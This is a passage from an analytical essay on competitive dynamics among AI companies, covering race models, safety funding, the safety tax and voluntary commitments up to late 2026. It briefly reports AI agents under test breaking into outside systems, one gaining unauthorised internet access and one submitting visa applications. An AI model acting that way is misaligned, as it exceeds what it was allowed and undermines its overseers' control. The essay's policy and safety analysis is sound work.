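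This is compatible with Armstrong's finding because the two models concern different kinds of information. Armstrong's teams learn how capable everyone is and then make one final choice, so the information mainly shows them when cutting corners would win. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies learn what their rivals are doing while they can still respond, so each knows that cheating will start a race. Knowing what rivals are doing is therefore more useful for restraint than knowing who is ahead.

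Even information about conduct can backfire if it arrives only a little faster. In *Racing to Ruin*, quicker detection means that a company loses less by waiting for its rival to stop first. At intermediate levels of trust, a modest improvement in transparency can therefore remove the equilibrium in which both companies stop early, though a larger one restores it.

The model treats unreleased systems as harmless, which is too optimistic. *We can't trust them completely* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Alan Chan and Sam Manning, who have written with senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, say that in many cases "internal safeguards have not been deployed". If unreleased systems are dangerous too, a hidden race exposes everyone to a hazard that neither rivals nor the public can see.

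### How much of the danger comes from the race?

Gan adds rivals to his takeoff model to quantify the problem. Three identical companies each choose a fixed share of compute for capability research. A catastrophe at any of them destroys the value of all three. If they survive, each keeps its basic business, and one also wins a prize for commercial leadership worth half of the industry's total value. Arriving early helps a company win the prize but does not guarantee it. A company with a year's lead over two rivals tied with each other has a 55% chance.

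When the three companies race, the result is the full-speed takeoff described earlier, which lasts 18 months and has a 75% probability of catastrophe. If a common rule held all three to the share of compute for capability research that is best for them jointly, that share would fall from 50% to 0.06%. The takeoff would then last 69 months, and the probability of catastrophe would be 6%.

The calculation behind the 69 months leaves out the benefits to customers and any losses outside the industry, so it doesn't estimate what is best for society. It also assumes that the companies can suspend almost all capability research for years. A shared rule that delayed completion by at most 12 months would lower the probability of disaster to 47%, just low enough to make a safe outcome more likely.

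The gap between 18 and 69 months comes from how much safety each company demands in return for a month's delay. Acting together, the companies accept another month if it lowers the cumulative hazard by at least 0.0025, enough to make up for getting their money later. A company in the race requires about 0.083, or 33 times as much. There are two reasons for the difference:

- When one company slows down, all three benefit from the lower hazard, but that company alone pays for its delay. Gan calls this the hazard externality, and it adds 0.005.
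- The company also becomes less likely to win the prize. This effect, which Gan calls the contest, adds 0.075.

The contest accounts for so much of this difference partly because Gan assumes that racing companies spend 50% of their compute on research, then makes the contest strong enough to explain that figure. The calculation shows that impatience and the hazard externality can't explain such fast racing by themselves, but it doesn't measure how strong the contest actually is. If a head start mattered half as much, the catastrophe probability would be 49% instead of 75%.

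Removing the contest alone would lower the probability from 75% to 12%, and removing the hazard externality alone would lower it to 33%. Either change would make safety more likely than not. The two effects multiply each other, so the share of the gap due to the contest depends on which effect Gan removes first.

| | Full-speed catastrophe probability of 75% | Full-speed catastrophe probability of 25% |
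|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe probability under a common rule | 6% | 4% |
| Share of the gap explained by the contest, if removed first | 91% | 69% |
| Share explained by the contest, if removed second | 39% | 20% |
| Average of the two | 65% | 44% |

At 25%, the hazard externality explains slightly more on average than the contest does. If that figure is below about 12%, or the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months, no contest, however strong, would make companies settle on spending half their compute on research.

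The companies in Gan's model also choose their research shares once, so they can't respond to each other's behaviour. This rules out the cooperation that sustains pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where a company holds back because its rival would retaliate if it didn't. Gan may therefore overstate how fast companies would race if they could watch each other closely.

### One careful company among three

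A company worried about safety might slow down alone and hope that others follow. Gan compares this with a rule that imposes the same research share on everyone.

| Research share of the careful company | Research share that its two rivals choose | Catastrophe probability if only one company slows | Catastrophe probability under a common rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
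| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |

One company's restraint achieves 27% to 30% of what the common rule would. Even if the company gives up almost all capability research, catastrophe remains more likely than not. Its rivals slow down a little, but that result is fragile. In the baseline, they don't respond to a very small cut by one company. If the prize were smaller relative to the basic business, they would respond by speeding up.

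Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, are more hopeful about commitments. According to a summary by UChicago Harris (2026), where two of them work, a company that convincingly commits to more safety and less speed should lead its competitors to slow down too, sometimes leaving everyone better off. The commitment has to be credible, though, and in Gan's model a voluntary promise to follow the common rule would not last, because each company would gain by breaking it.

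### Does the number of competitors matter?

Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors mainly study how the number of companies affects risk. Each company divides limited resources between speed and safety. Speed improves its chance of being first to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at a wide range of tasks. When more companies split the same total resources, each puts a larger share of its own into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in disaster.

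Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that companies expect to gain from reaching AGI only if the market is below a critical size. In a larger market, they expect to lose but race anyway. Dziuda explains that a disaster would hurt them whether or not they took part, so they may as well try to win. This could explain why some executives invest billions in AI while warning about it and asking for regulation, since a rule that slowed every company would serve their own interests.

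More resources per company always bring AGI closer, but their effect on risk depends on whether the industry is above the critical size. With few competitors, extra resources can reduce the risk, because companies can do more safety work as well as move faster. Above the critical size, they increase the risk. A limit on compute could therefore be harmful in a concentrated industry, at least if companies responded by cutting safety work. This conclusion assumes that companies are free to divide their resources as they choose, so it would not apply directly to a rule that protected the safety budget.

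Gan also finds that adding companies increases the danger, although each new company in his model brings its own compute. With two companies, the takeoff period lasts about 28 months and the catastrophe probability is 53%. With three, the figures are 18 months and 75%, and with four or five they are about 15 months and 81%. In these calculations, the total hazard for a given research share is the same however many companies there are. If each new company instead adds its own hazard, each company may slow down, but the total risk still rises in every case Gan calculates, up to five companies.

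The number of competitors also matters in *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019), which simulates a population of developers who copy whichever strategies do best. Unsafe developers work faster but may suffer a disaster. If they work 1.5 times as fast as safe developers and the finish is near, everyone develops safely when the chance of disaster is above 78%. Between 33% and 78%, unsafe development spreads even though developers would be better off if all of them were careful. Below 33%, they do better by taking the risk.

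With more competitors, the middle range of risk grows and the range in which everyone develops safely disappears, because a single reckless developer can win. Han and colleagues warn that regulation helps only in the middle range and can do harm when risk is low. As in the other models, they judge what is best by the developers' own payoffs. Counting harm to the public would justify regulation at lower levels of risk.

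### How companies have behaved

Competition could erode safety by leading companies to test less and loosen their own rules. There is some evidence of both. In April 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI was giving its staff and outside testers days to evaluate new models, down from months. The newspaper's sources blamed pressure to release models quickly, while OpenAI said that automation had made testing more efficient. The same month, OpenAI added a clause to its policy for managing severe risks, the Preparedness Framework, that lets it adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

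That clause is unusually direct evidence, because it makes one company's precautions depend on another's. Anthropic's case is less clear. It weakened its Responsible Scaling Policy, the equivalent set of rules, in February 2026. *AI Safety Findings Keep Losing to Product Timelines* (Voss, 2026) attributes this to competitive pressure, but at about that time Anthropic was also in a dispute with the Pentagon over its refusal to allow its technology in autonomous weapons. Shorter tests don't prove that competition is the cause either, since a monopolist would also want to earn money sooner.

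Companies have also accepted real costs for the sake of safety:

- In April 2026, Anthropic withheld its Claude Mythos Preview model, which had exposed thousands of software flaws, according to *Rogue agents, shelved models and calls to slow down* (2026).
- In August, OpenAI paused its largest reinforcement learning run, a form of training by trial and error. Its GPT-6 Astra model had received a "Critical" rating for cybersecurity under the company's own framework. Voss reports that some business customers lost access in the middle of their work.
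- In late September, OpenAI dropped a planned release, as reported in the Otago Daily Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns* (2026).
- By the end of November, Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could catch up, according to Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

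These decisions are hard to reconcile with a race in which every company must deploy as fast as it can. They fit better with Armstrong's model, in which the leader can take precautions when its lead is comfortable, or with the middle range in Fudenberg and Koh's model. They may also reflect factors that none of these models include, such as fear of lawsuits or employees who care about safety.

Three of the four decisions delayed a release, and only OpenAI's August pause stopped training. A company that withholds a model from customers can still use it to build the next one, so it may not be slowing the research race at all. Withholding a model also means rivals take longer to see what the company has built. Withholding can protect the public from misuse, but unless outsiders can inspect the company's internal work, it gives competitors less reason to believe the company is holding back.

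## Can funding and research priorities put safety ahead?

A company that slows down alone may fall behind its rivals. Funding more safety research avoids this problem because no company has to slow down. How much this funding can achieve depends on how quickly the extra money produces knowledge, and on whether that knowledge also helps companies build stronger models.

### How much goes to safety now

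The available figures for AI safety spending count different things, so they do not add up to a reliable total. The biggest philanthropic funder by far is Coefficient Giving, according to the *AI safety funder bulletin*. Its AI fund lists 184 grants for 2025 and 46 for 2026. One of its grantees is Redwood Research, a nonprofit that investigated the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. Redwood runs on a $36 million grant, as Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*. Other funders give smaller or less clearly defined amounts:

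- Longview Philanthropy directed over $60 million in 2025, more than twice its 2024 figure, and Macroscopic Ventures plans to donate $100 million in 2026, according to the *AI safety funder bulletin*. Some of this may go to other causes.
- The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave about $34 million in 2025. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* puts AI's share at 86%, based on a brief look at the website of each of the 89 organisations it supported.
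- A joint fund of AI developers and philanthropists, set up in late 2023, has a little over $10 million, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*.
- The UK's AI Security Institute leads the Alignment Project, a coalition of governments, companies and charities that started in 2025 with about £15 million. Four Canadian projects will each get up to $165,000 a year through it, according to Brooks (2026), in *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*.

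Adding these amounts together would count some money twice. The research group FAR.AI secured over $30 million in 2025, and *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists Coefficient Giving and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among the group's supporters.

The field also employs few people. Stephen McAleese estimated in 2025 that about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety and about 500 on governance and other non-technical work. In China, the research group Concordia AI counted 57 papers on frontier AI safety in April 2026, up from around 36 in June 2025. EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) found no figure for how much money reaches independent researchers there.

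Companies probably spend far more than philanthropists do. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) breaks down the company's compute, and safety work used about 6% of its AI research compute in one week of July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). This share doesn't measure total effort, because safety research usually needs less compute than training frontier models, as Anthropic points out in comments reported by the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026).

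Even so, 6% is a lot of money. Anthropic spent $5.56 billion on compute and infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026, according to *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026). If roughly two thirds of that went to research, the 6% for safety would be worth a little over $200 million a quarter, and the other research would be worth about $3.5 billion.

In 2024, Yoshua Bengio and others called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. In 2023, OpenAI had promised to use 20% of the compute it had secured to align superintelligence over four years, but it disbanded the team responsible less than a year later.

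Philanthropy may be about to grow. *AI safety philanthropic capital* (Chuzeville, 2026) cites an estimate of $370 billion in philanthropic assets, which could support $37 billion to $100 billion of giving a year across all causes. Much of the new money would come from people who own shares in AI companies. How much could reach AI safety depends on when they can sell those shares, how fast they give, and what else they care about. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) suspects that existing funders are also exposed to AI shares. A crash in those shares could cut safety budgets, although one of Chen's commenters thinks the money would matter less in that case. Owning AI shares also gives donors a financial reason to prefer research grants to policies that would slow the companies down.

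### What extra compute buys

In Gan's model of three racing companies, each uses 5% of its compute for safety research. Requiring all three to devote 25% would lower the probability of catastrophe from 75.0% to 53.6%, still slightly more likely than not. The common speed rule described earlier lowers it to 6% without increasing the share of compute used for safety.

One reason is that extra compute has diminishing returns. For a safety share s, the model sets the speed of learning, relative to the speed at a 5% share, at

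0.5 + 0.5 × √(s / 5%).

Half of researchers' initial learning speed comes from learning that needs no dedicated compute. The other half grows with the square root of the share of compute spent on safety, so multiplying that share by five makes researchers learn only 1.62 times as fast. To double their learning speed, a company would have to spend 45% of its compute on safety.

The companies also respond by racing harder. Once safety research has removed much of the danger, another month of delay reduces it by less, so each company has less reason to wait. When safety research gets 25% of compute, the companies raise capability research from 50% of compute to 75%, which leaves none to serve customers. If capability research stayed at 50%, Gan's formulas would give a catastrophe probability of about 46%.

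| Safety share of every company | Speed of learning | Catastrophe probability if capability research stays at 50% | Catastrophe probability if companies race | Catastrophe probability with a common rule on speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.00 | 75% | 75% | 6% |
| 10% | 1.21 | 65% | 68% | 5% |
| 25% | 1.62 | 46% | 54% | 4% |

The square root is an assumption, so the table can't be used to determine how much compute safety researchers could use well. But it suggests that better methods could achieve more than extra chips. If researchers learned twice as much from each month of safety research, racing companies would raise capability research to 95% of compute, but the probability of catastrophe would fall to 44%. If researchers learned 25% more each month, the probability would fall only to 66%.

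The timing of safety work also matters. In Gan's paper on compute allocation, a developer with no rivals keeps capability research at 50% of its compute and takes the extra safety compute from customers. Devoting a constant 14.8% to safety lowers the probability to 58%. Starting with more than a third and cutting back later lowers it to 51%, for the same loss to customers. Customers lose less from early safety work because the developer has fewer chips and weaker models to offer them at that point. The knowledge gained also protects against nearly all of the later danger.

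The compute could come from capability research instead. In the same calibration, this option sacrifices less when capability research takes more than 64% of all compute, because a small cut then barely slows the research. According to Anthropic's accounts, at least 73% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers. That figure includes free users and internal use, so capability research may still take less than 64%.

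*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes taking compute from capability research and giving most of it to customers. In its illustrative example, capability research falls from 64% of compute to 19%. Of the 45 percentage points this frees, customers get 32, while safety and other non-capability research gets seven. That split is reasonable if safety research has steeply diminishing returns, because most of the benefit then comes from slowing capability progress.

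### How automation changes the safety tax

The safety tax is the extra cost of building an AI system safely, compared with building an equally capable one without precautions. A careful company can keep up with a careless one if the tax is low, but if it is high, companies need either a large lead or an agreement that they will all take the precautions.

Progress in most technologies does little to change the safety tax, but progress in AI can change it because AI can do research. Cotton-Barratt (2024), in *AI safety tax dynamics*, argues that the tax rises if companies automate capability research before safety research, because the same safety budget has to keep up with faster progress. Automating safety research first lowers the tax. AI might also help rivals negotiate and enforce agreements, which would make a high tax easier to pay.

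Cotton-Barratt expects the tax to peak when AI is mildly to moderately superintelligent. He thinks systems about as smart as people would struggle to build an independent power base or run a secret research lab. By the time AI is far beyond human ability, researchers and their AI systems will probably have worked out much of the theory of alignment. In between, AI may be superhuman at some kinds of research but poor at others, so one field could advance much faster than the rest. The 2026 attacks by AI agents make the early period look more dangerous than he assumed, although none of them came close to threatening humanity.

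Capability research may well advance faster than alignment research because it is easier to score. Developers can test whether a new training method improves a model's results, and they can train AI on tasks with clear scores. Good alignment research may also need what Cotton-Barratt calls philosophical competence, the ability to reason well about questions that nobody can yet test. He expects AI to have enough of it by the time it approaches strong superintelligence. In a reply to his essay, Will Aldred put the chance that superintelligence has enough of it by default at only 30% or 40%. Aldred noted that OpenAI's o1 model, from 2024, had improved far more in mathematics and science than in writing, which is harder to mark. Cotton-Barratt answered that safety needs only a weaker kind of competence, which developers could train on toy problems whose answers they already know.

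The most detailed figures on automation from 2026 don't show which field is ahead. Claude "leads" about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, meaning that it does most of a task while people supervise (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). The share was under 1% in February, according to IT之家, and Claude did not work fully autonomously on any task that Anthropic measured. The company sorted about 15,000 tasks into categories, then had Claude investigate how staff did them and a separate Claude model grade the level of automation. Grades from a Claude model are weak evidence of Claude's contribution, but a rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is probably too large to be only a grading error.

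Outside reviewers also take the trend seriously. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluation group METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

All of this covers AI research in general, so Anthropic would have to publish separate figures for alignment and capability work to show whether automation is raising or lowering the safety tax. The compute figures are at least a reason for concern. AI-driven research used about 12% of Anthropic's research compute in the July week, twice as much as all safety work, though the two categories may overlap. If companies divide automated research in the same proportions as other research, most of it will go to capability.

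### When safety research makes AI more capable

The main objection to funding safety research is that it often improves capability too. The best-known case is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and the developer trains the model to produce the kind they prefer. Safety researchers helped develop it to teach models goals that nobody can write down precisely. In 2022, OpenAI found that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. By the end of the year, RLHF had helped make ChatGPT a success, and investment in AI soared.

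It is hard to say how much of that would have happened anyway. Paul Christiano, one of the method's inventors, argued in 2023 that its effect on the pace of AI had been fairly small, because companies would soon have found other ways to make models useful. He may be right, but the example still shows that funding for alignment can produce a better product, which then attracts far more money than the original grant.

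Safety benchmarks have a similar problem, because some of them closely track general capability. In the 2024 study *Safetywashing*, Richard Ren and colleagues combined many language models' results on standard capability tests into one score for each model, then checked how closely each safety benchmark followed that score. Several followed it closely, including TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. A company could improve its "safety" results on these benchmarks just by training a stronger model. Other benchmarks behaved differently, such as a test of knowledge useful for making weapons, on which stronger models looked less safe because they answered more questions correctly. The study shows that some benchmarks don't separate safety progress from capability gains, but it doesn't show that safety research speeds up capability.

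Direct measurements of the spillover are still lacking. Gan assumes its size, and his results suggest that it is worth measuring. He considers a regulator that must set compute shares before knowing how safety research works. If the regulator doesn't know whether safety work also advances capability, the catastrophe probability can be up to 5.9 percentage points higher than necessary. Uncertainty about how productive safety research is matters much less. With a spillover, customers lose less from extra safety work because better models arrive sooner, so an informed regulator could require more of it.

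In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) propose a way to classify compute when the line between safety and capability research is unclear. They would rather count some harmless work as capability research than let companies relabel capability research as safety. Only narrowly defined safety work would be exempt from their limit on capability compute. Most RLHF would probably count as capability research, and some useful alignment work might too.

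Companies already have a commercial reason to fund work that also makes their products better, so a grantmaker is more likely to pay for something new by supporting work that companies have less reason to do. Examples include testing whether a model is hiding its goals and investigating a company's accident from outside.

### Could partial safety make a failure worse?

The philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, make a more radical objection. They imagine a climber who is certain to fall and who asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk won't save her, but it will let her climb higher, so she will fall further. They apply the same reasoning to AI in three steps:

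1. A serious failure will happen at some point. They define this as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse things are likely to be.
3. Safety measures postpone the first failure until AI is more powerful.

If all three are true, safety measures make things worse in expectation. The argument doesn't apply to sterilising surgical instruments, because clean instruments don't become more dangerous.

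The argument depends mostly on its first step. Suppose that AI passes through ten levels of power, with a 10% chance of failing at each, and that the damage equals the number of the level at which it first fails. The expected damage is 3.0. A safety measure that halves the chance of failure at each level makes the failures that do happen slightly later and larger, raising their average level from 4.6 to 5.1. But the expected damage falls to 2.0, because the chance of avoiding failure altogether rises from 35% to 60%. If the levels went on forever, failure would be certain, and the same measure would double the expected damage from 10 to 20.

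The argument therefore depends on whether people stop developing stronger systems or safety improves fast enough to limit the total risk. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that safety will improve that fast, because it depends on fallible people and machines and needs near-perfect precision, while almost any careless use of great power does damage. Even if AI became equally good at causing and preventing harm, they expect random shifts in that balance to lead eventually to disaster.

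Cappelen and colleagues also consider the reply that people learn from failures. They answer that if safety measures make one climb worse, the same measures will make each later climb worse too. This answer is less convincing for AI, because a disaster that killed 10,000 people would probably change how governments treated the next system. A larger first failure might even persuade people to stop for good. Cappelen and colleagues find that hope naive but admit they have no decisive argument against it.

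Another reply is that people can limit the damage instead of preventing the failure. Cappelen and colleagues accept that this can work for ordinary harms, as when an antiviral treats a known virus. They doubt it would work against a very powerful system, since some harms are irreversible and repairs would depend on the same fallible institutions.

Even if the argument fails in general, a safety measure that makes AI look reliable can still attract investment and speed up development, much as RLHF did. Funders have more reason to worry about this when nothing limits how fast companies develop AI.

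### Grants, prizes, compute, people and tools

Grants are the most flexible way for outsiders to influence research, and they can pay for people who do not answer to an AI company. But outside researchers cannot compete with AI companies on scale. Anthropic spends roughly $40 million a day on research compute, according to the estimate above, which is more than Redwood's entire $36 million grant.

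Prizes pay only for results, so they suit problems where judges can recognise a solution. For much of alignment, judges can't do that yet. In 2022 the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, offered prizes for ways to get an AI system to report what it knows. It received 197 proposals and paid out $274,000, but nobody solved the problem. The contest was still a cheap way to collect ideas and find promising researchers.

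Public compute helps most where researchers have little of their own. If returns diminish as Gan assumes, a university group with few chips should learn more from an extra chip than a company that already spends hundreds of millions of dollars on safety compute. But many important experiments need access to the strongest models, which public data centres cannot provide unless companies cooperate.

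Hiring is slower, because new researchers need training and supervision. Coefficient Giving funds courses, mentoring and career changes, and decides on career grants within six weeks, according to the *AI safety funder bulletin*. In a field with about 600 technical researchers, a few hundred more would make a noticeable difference. Researchers who join AI companies get to study the newest models, but their employers can move them to capability work.

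Openly shared safety tools can reach every company at once, and no company falls behind by using them. They are also the most direct way to make each month of safety research more productive, which in Gan's model helps more than buying compute. Across the improvements he tests, racing companies offset 26% to 34% of the safety gain by moving faster. A tool would have to make safety research nearly twice as productive to lower the probability of catastrophe from 75% to below 50% while the race continues.

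## Can companies restrain themselves and each other?

Some leaders of AI companies think they can make the race safer by setting an example or by making promises that rivals match.

### The race to the top

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that Anthropic's founders wanted to reduce the risk from other companies' models as well as their own, through what he calls a race to the top. Anthropic publishes its safety techniques so that others can adopt them. Its responsible practices also attract researchers, and sometimes customers and press attention, so rivals copy them to compete. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that once a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

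Amodei denies that this means rushing to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI. He does admit to "a real tension", since getting ahead gives a company more influence over its rivals but also speeds up the field. He thinks that Anthropic has made many mistakes in handling this tension but that its record supports the strategy.

Gan's model gives a rough estimate of how much influence a careful company would need to offset the risk it adds by competing. In the model, a third competitor raises the probability of catastrophe from 53% to 75%, so a company that joins as the third must cut the industry's cumulative hazard by about 45% to offset its own entry. Persuading all three companies to raise their safety research from 5% to 25% of compute would roughly achieve this. The comparison may be unfair to Anthropic, because its founders and investors might otherwise have built up a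 different third company.

The recruiting mechanism probably does more to spread the publication of safety tests than to spread slower development. A researcher with two job offers can easily see which company publishes its safety tests, and the other company can easily start publishing its own. Slower development is harder to see from outside, and a company that copies it gives up much more, because rivals that don't slow down get ahead. Amodei now wants speed limits that bind every company, which suggests he doesn't expect companies to slow down just because another sets an example.

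### Which practices have spread?

Safety frameworks fit Amodei's account fairly well. In these documents, a company sets out the dangerous capabilities it will test for and the precautions it will take. Anthropic published one in September 2023, and OpenAI followed in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. However, the British government had asked leading companies to publish their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023, so Anthropic's rivals had another reason to write theirs.

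Other practices started elsewhere. OpenAI published a system card, a report on a model's risks and test results, with GPT-4 in March 2023, and such reports later became common. Outside testing spread partly through government. In May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let American officials evaluate new models before release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026). A month earlier, Anthropic had withheld Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability. Fear of what such models could do explains the agreement at least as plausibly as competition for recruits does.

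Outsiders have found it hard to judge how good the government's reviews are. In September, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged President Trump to publish the voluntary framework behind the reviews, which the administration had kept confidential.

### Did companies keep their earlier promises?

In July 2023, seven companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including security testing before release and protection of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Four of the companies then founded the Frontier Model Forum to advance safety research and share information, according to the law firm Akin's *White House Partners with Industry on AI Commitments*. Sixteen companies had signed the commitments by the following summer.

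Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies on what they had disclosed publicly. The average score was 53%, and the highest was OpenAI's 83%. For protecting model weights, the average was only 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. A company might guard its weights well and say nothing about it, so these scores don't measure security, but they do show that the public often couldn't check whether a company had kept its word.

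Sixteen companies made more ambitious commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024. They promised to publish safety frameworks by February 2025 and to define levels of risk they would consider intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those levels. This could have slowed development, but each company chose its own thresholds.

Twenty companies eventually signed, and by the end of 2025 METR counted twelve companies with published frameworks. Some were late. xAI published a draft in February 2025 and promised a final version within three months, but took six. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a model card, its version of a system card. The card appeared weeks later, and 60 British politicians accused the company of breaking its Seoul promise.

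Companies can also change a framework once following it puts them at a disadvantage. Anthropic weakened its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, removing a promise not to train more capable models unless adequate safeguards were ready. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told *Time* that it made little sense to keep such a commitment alone while competitors went ahead. If the company that introduced the idea of a race to the top did not keep a unilateral limit on its training, other companies are unlikely to keep one.

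### What companies promised in 2026

In the summer of 2026, several companies disclosed that models under test had broken into outside systems. In the most serious case, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Anthropic reported four cases and Meta reported one, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

In July, employees of the leading companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which 1,386 people have now signed, including the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The signatories warned that automated AI research could advance faster than people's ability to understand or control the results, and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI development. The letter does not commit any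 company to anything. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, added that he would like companies to start designing such tools voluntarily, before the government gets involved.

OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks that August. It then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October because a research model had gained limited internet access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes the changes that followed, including training without live internet access. The second pause probably did more to improve containment than to slow the race. Even at the start of the takeoff period, when a pause is most valuable in Gan's model, a 12-day pause by one of three companies would lower a 75% probability of catastrophe by only about 0.4 percentage points.

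Amodei's September essay called for companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and then for coordination with other governments. He also promised that, regardless of what others did, Anthropic would give outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access so that they could check its training methods as well as its finished models, verify that it kept its commitments and report incidents. Amodei compares these evaluators to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. By November, Anthropic had begun working with the evaluators.

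These embedded evaluators can make a promise to slow down believable, but unlike bank supervisors, they have no legal power to demand changes, and Anthropic could end the arrangement. They would be more useful if rivals accepted evaluators too. At present, OpenAI may learn that Anthropic is keeping its promises without Anthropic learning the same about OpenAI.

On 29 September, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, also called the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Its four layers work as follows:

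1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and makes sure they don't break into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the other three layers and makes sure that the company acts on them.

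On the day of the signing, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed staff safety warnings months before the attacks (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The first two layers might not have helped, since executives can ignore an internal team. The fourth layer addresses this more directly, because it brings warnings to directors who don't run the company.

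The White House announced no way to enforce the Accord. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' self-policing. Microsoft, Amazon and all Chinese developers are not part of the Accord.

The government has since put some pressure on the signatories. In October, its new AI task force took its first action after an Anthropic model under test submitted visa applications (Gold, 2026, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*). The task force also told companies to report such incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

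In December, the companies agreed to deadlines. By the end of the month, each is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By the end of January 2027, each should have minimum standards for those controls and aim to hold a board committee meeting. But the pledges are still voluntary and the auditors have no deadline for finishing, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). Ordinary companies also hire their own financial auditors, but the law sets standards for those audits and penalties for auditors who ignore them.

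On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, made the most direct proposal for limiting capability. They suggested that companies agree on how far AI may exceed human ability and raise the limit only after showing that their safeguards are good enough. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that they suggested using perplexity as the measure, which falls as a model gets better at predicting text. A model that typically gives the correct next word a one-in-eight chance has a perplexity of eight.

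Kaplan replied on 4 December in Anthropic's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to work on the problem with OpenAI, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. A limit based on perplexity would also push companies towards reinforcement learning, which can make a model much better at completing tasks without making it better at predicting text. Limits on training compute have a similar weakness, since Kaplan says better algorithms have recently contributed more to capability than extra compute has. The companies would need to agree on a measure before they could agree on a limit. Neither choice is neutral, because any limit would first constrain whichever company scored highest on the chosen measure.

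| Promise or decision | Who checks it | What a breach costs | Does it limit speed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's pauses in August and September | OpenAI | Nothing, because OpenAI decides when to stop and restart | Yes, for about two weeks each time |
| Anthropic's embedded evaluators | Outsiders with employee-like access | Damage to its reputation | No |
| White House Accord | An auditor that the company hires, and its own board | No set penalty | No |
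| Altman and Brockman's capability limits | Nobody yet | Nothing yet | Yes, if companies adopt them |

### Why the Accord may not slow the race

Gan's formula for the cut in cumulative hazard that a racing company demands in return for a month's delay is

N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π.

Here N is the number of companies, r is the monthly cost of getting their money later, κ is how much a month's head start improves a company's odds of winning the commercial prize, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. With Gan's values, this is 3 × 0.0025 + 0.075 × 2 × 0.5, or about 0.083, as mentioned earlier.

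The Accord changes none of these four numbers. Even if an auditor confirmed that every control works, a month's head start would still raise the company's odds against each rival by about 8%. Audits could lead companies to do more or better safety work, which would lower the risk. But Gan finds that turning the four layers into law would still leave each company free to choose its speed.

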